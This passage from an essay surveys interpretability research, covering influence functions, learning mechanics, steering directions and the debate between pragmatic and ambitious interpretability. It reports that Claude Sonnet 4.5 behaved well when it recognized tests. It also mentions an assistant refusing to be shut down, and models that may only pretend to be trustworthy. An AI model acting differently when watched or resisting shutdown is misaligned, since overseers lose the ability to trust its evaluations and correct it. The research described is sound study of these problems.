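The agreement is weaker for networks with attention, which lets distant parts of an image affect each other. On small photographs the median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that averages whole images. These networks often produced a more coherent object than the predicted mosaic, and the theory doesn't explain how.

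Researchers also disagree about why the networks are local. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, attribute locality to correlations between pixels in the data, because the best linear denoiser is similarly local without being convolutional. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, consider neither explanation sufficient. They trained five versions of one architecture on the same 1,000 faces. A version with an extra pooling layer, which widens the area each pixel depends on, mostly copied training images. One with the standard area but fewer channels produced blurred faces.

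By contrast, Simon and colleagues cite experiments in which convolutional networks and transformers generated nearly identical images from the same noise. Architecture may matter more when there is little data, as in Levine and Weiss's experiment, but none of these results settles the question.

Kamb and Ganguli's formula is local interpolation, because it blends stored pixels by similarity and ends with a nearest neighbor. It also fits on two lines, so interpolation doesn't by itself make a network incomprehensible.

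The formula still needs the training images. For 50,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, it compares each patch with about 51 million others, so a person needs a computer to predict a picture. Kamb and Ganguli derived the formula from general principles without examining the networks' internal steps, so its match with the networks' outputs does not show that the networks compute them by comparing patches. The experiments also provide little evidence about rare inputs, because every picture starts from ordinary random noise.

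### Tracing an answer to training examples

For language models, researchers look for the examples behind an answer with influence functions, a method from statistics. An influence function estimates how an output would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. For an example z and an output score f,

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z),

where L(z) is the loss on that example and H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change.

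Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, which is its answer to every question, and the loss is ½(θ − y)². Training on the answers 2, 4, 6 and 8 sets θ to their average, 5. For the example with answer 8, the gradient is 5 − 8 = −3 and the second derivative of the loss, H, is 1, so the example's influence on θ is 3. Each example has a weight of ¼, so the method predicts, without retraining, that removing this one would lower θ by 0.75, to 4.25. Retraining without it gives 4.

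Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation of H to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, they looked for the training passages that most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages, including one about Anglican churches in the American colonies, shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the refusal but had little to do with its subject. For the largest model, the top passages shared a theme. In one, a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and in another, a man is close to death in a desert.

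Influence was usually spread over many passages, so typical answers did not come from memorizing a few. But the list of influential passages doesn't explain what makes a refusal to shut down similar to a story about a desert. Explaining that would require examining the model's internal features, which might encode a rule.

Grosse and colleagues also expect the method to miss the formation of complex circuits, because it considers only small changes around the final weights. They searched only part of the training text. Later evaluations differ on how well the method works. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that it performed relatively poorly on several tasks. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that a simple keyword search beats methods of this kind on some benchmarks and loses on others.

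Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a more controlled test on small models. They removed all the sentences they could find with a certain grammatical pattern or fact, retrained the model, and kept only the questions that it could no longer answer. They then checked how many of the ten most influential sentences for each question came from the removed set. The best results were:

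| What the model had learned | Share of the top ten from the removed set |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, such as the capital of France | 35% |

Keyword search found the relevant sentences for "himself" every time. Many of the other influential sentences were indirectly relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only half of the fact, for example Paris but not France. Ruis and colleagues also used influence functions to compare the documents behind factual and mathematical answers, so similar caution applies to their results.

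Retraining without particular data is the obvious way to check its effect, but *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports that this took about 5,700 GPU-hours for a study of grammar in small models. For images, Dai and Gifford avoided retraining by building an ensemble of diffusion models from which they could delete a training example and all its effects exactly, according to MIT's *When AI art has no author*. Most images generated after training on large datasets could not be traced to particular training data, as Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) reports, and the link to any single source weakened as the dataset grew. When many examples support the same output, even a perfect attribution method would not find a single example responsible for it.

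Tracing a model's behavior to its training data is most useful for finding where it was learned and which data to change. It can suggest causes for a single failure, but it doesn't show what the model computed. It also needs an input to start from, so it can't reveal which rare inputs will cause failures.

### A physics of training

Simon and colleagues propose a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics. Like Lillicrap and Kording, they start with the architecture, objective and learning rule, but they also include the structure of the data and want quantitative predictions. The theory would describe averages and other coarse statistics, much as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking each molecule.

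With the usual settings, the best step size for gradient descent changes as a network gets wider. Theorists found a way to scale the settings so that it stays nearly constant, so developers can now tune the step size on a small model and use it for a large one. Researchers have also found simple power laws that relate a model's loss to its size. For example, if the reducible part of the loss falls as N^−0.1, where N is the number of parameters, ten times as many parameters reduce it by 21%. No theory yet reliably predicts the exponent, and the law doesn't specify which additional questions the larger model will get right.

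Lillicrap and Kording doubted that the comparison with gases would work for brains. Gas atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and shaped by a lifetime of experience. A network's weights are more like brain cells. Learning mechanics largely avoids this problem by predicting totals and averages, but safety researchers often need to explain a single answer from a network.

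Simon and colleagues expect their theory, learning mechanics, to complement work on circuits rather than replace it. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. The theory could establish when features really are directions, or why training produces a particular circuit. Circuit researchers also find things for it to explain, such as the waves in networks that learn modular addition. They concede that the theory would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. It might predict how often a model fails, but explaining a particular failure would still require mechanistic interpretability.

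### Reading and steering broad directions

Representation-level methods use directions in a model's activations without tracing the circuits behind them. Researchers can get a direction by comparing two prompts that differ in one respect:

v = h(prompt with the concept) − h(prompt without it),

where h is the list of activations at some layer. Measuring how far new activations extend along v shows whether the concept is active. Replacing h with h − cv, where c sets the strength, suppresses it. This is called steering.

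In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind describes a case from the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, mostly because the model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it recognized one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers had hoped would supply cleaner directions, did no better.

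The experiment helps explain the model's overall behavior, but it doesn't show how Sonnet recognizes a test or why it misbehaved on a particular prompt. Steering might also cause bad behavior as a side effect, and Nanda's team describes ruling this out as a core difficulty. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same size would be one check.

Reading a direction takes little enough compute to do on every input, but the direction may not mean the same thing on rare inputs. Google DeepMind's researchers had expected detectors built from sparse autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but the detectors mostly did not.

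Dan Hendrycks, who makes the argument from size with Hiscott, is more hopeful about such methods. According to Glitchwire's *rethinking mechanistic interpretability in ai*, he thinks safety requires points of leverage, not full understanding. He may be right, but that doesn't affect the brevity premise, because people can control something without understanding it.

### Pragmatic and ambitious aims

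Google DeepMind's team used the Sonnet case as its main example when it announced its pragmatic approach in December 2025. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations. It concluded that it had learned too little this way, because nobody knew how accurate the reconstructions needed to be.

The team now ties each project to a proxy task, a measurable problem in a current model that stands in for a safety goal. One such task is to discover a hidden goal that other researchers trained into a model. The team tries the simplest methods first. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda also presents the change as a turn toward research that can be tested on current models. The team still considers full reverse-engineering one bet among several. Its reasons for doubt include persistent reconstruction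 errors, self-repair, and the long series of actions that models now take.

Leo Gao, first author on the weight-sparse transformers work, defends the aim of full understanding. Gao argues that behavior may not reveal whether a model is trustworthy or only pretending to be. Behavioral experiments give a few clues at a time, like adding print statements to a faulty program, while understanding the mechanism is more like using a debugger. Gao also expects future systems to differ from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it will stop working.

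Gao thinks researchers can measure progress toward this aim, because existing methods still score zero on the strictest tests of an explanation. Simpler circuits are one sign of progress. The 2022 circuit for completing sentences about John and Mary had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Sparse transformers need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviors of similar complexity. The comparison favors the sparse transformers because, as Gao acknowledges, researchers trained them to have simple circuits. Gao also accepts that full understanding may be impossible.

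One reply to Gao is that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind. To answer even one question with certainty, researchers would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. They could settle for strong evidence, but then their aim would be hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging interpretability by the success of its interventions. Methods that examine a model's internals require more resources than methods that ignore them, but both are judged by the same score. Researchers therefore keep the methods that raise the score, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. Sonnet is a fair example, because the winning method was a single direction that explains little. The Google DeepMind team answers that a proxy task can test understanding too, for instance by checking whether an explanation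 correctly predicts the effect of a new intervention.

The dispute has not ended in 2026. Anthropic's team also turned toward more immediate problems, while the Alignment Research Center used small networks to set a much stricter standard for the ambitious side. The two sides mostly disagree about which research will be useful in time, and neither side's success so far shows whether a complete explanation of a large model exists.

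### Explanations that hold only in one region

A mathematician who replied to Gao raised a different possibility, that each small region of inputs has a valid mechanistic explanation but the whole input space has none.

ReLU networks come close to this. As long as the same hidden units are active, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The absolute-value network has two such regions, with the formulas x and −x. But a network with ten inputs and one layer of 100 hidden units can have up to about 2 × 10¹³ regions, each with an exact formula containing eleven numbers. The complete list of formulas is technically a global explanation, but it would be too long for anyone to read.

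Explaining a network region by region can also miss a simpler account of the whole. Nanda and colleagues studied a network that adds modulo 113 by combining positions on circles in the same way for every pair of numbers. One could instead describe it with two regions, saying that it adds the numbers where the sum is below 113 and adds them and subtracts 113 elsewhere. That description gives the right answers, but the network doesn't compute them that way.

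In other cases there may be nothing simpler to find. A flat map of one city can be almost perfect, but no flat map shows the whole Earth without distortion, so people use an atlas. Similarly, if a model had a collection of local explanations, someone could look up the relevant one to understand why the model failed on a particular input, even without a compact rule for the whole model. This would count against the brevity premise.

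Readers of an atlas that explains a network region by region would still need a way to find the explanation that applies to a given input. A rare input might fall near the edge of a region or in one that nobody has mapped, and guaranteeing that the model never does something would require checking every region. Gao and colleagues needed a day per circuit. If each region took as long, one person would need more than 2,700 years to map a million of them. Most of the work would have to be automated, and Google DeepMind's team reports that AI agents can already carry out some interpretability investigations.
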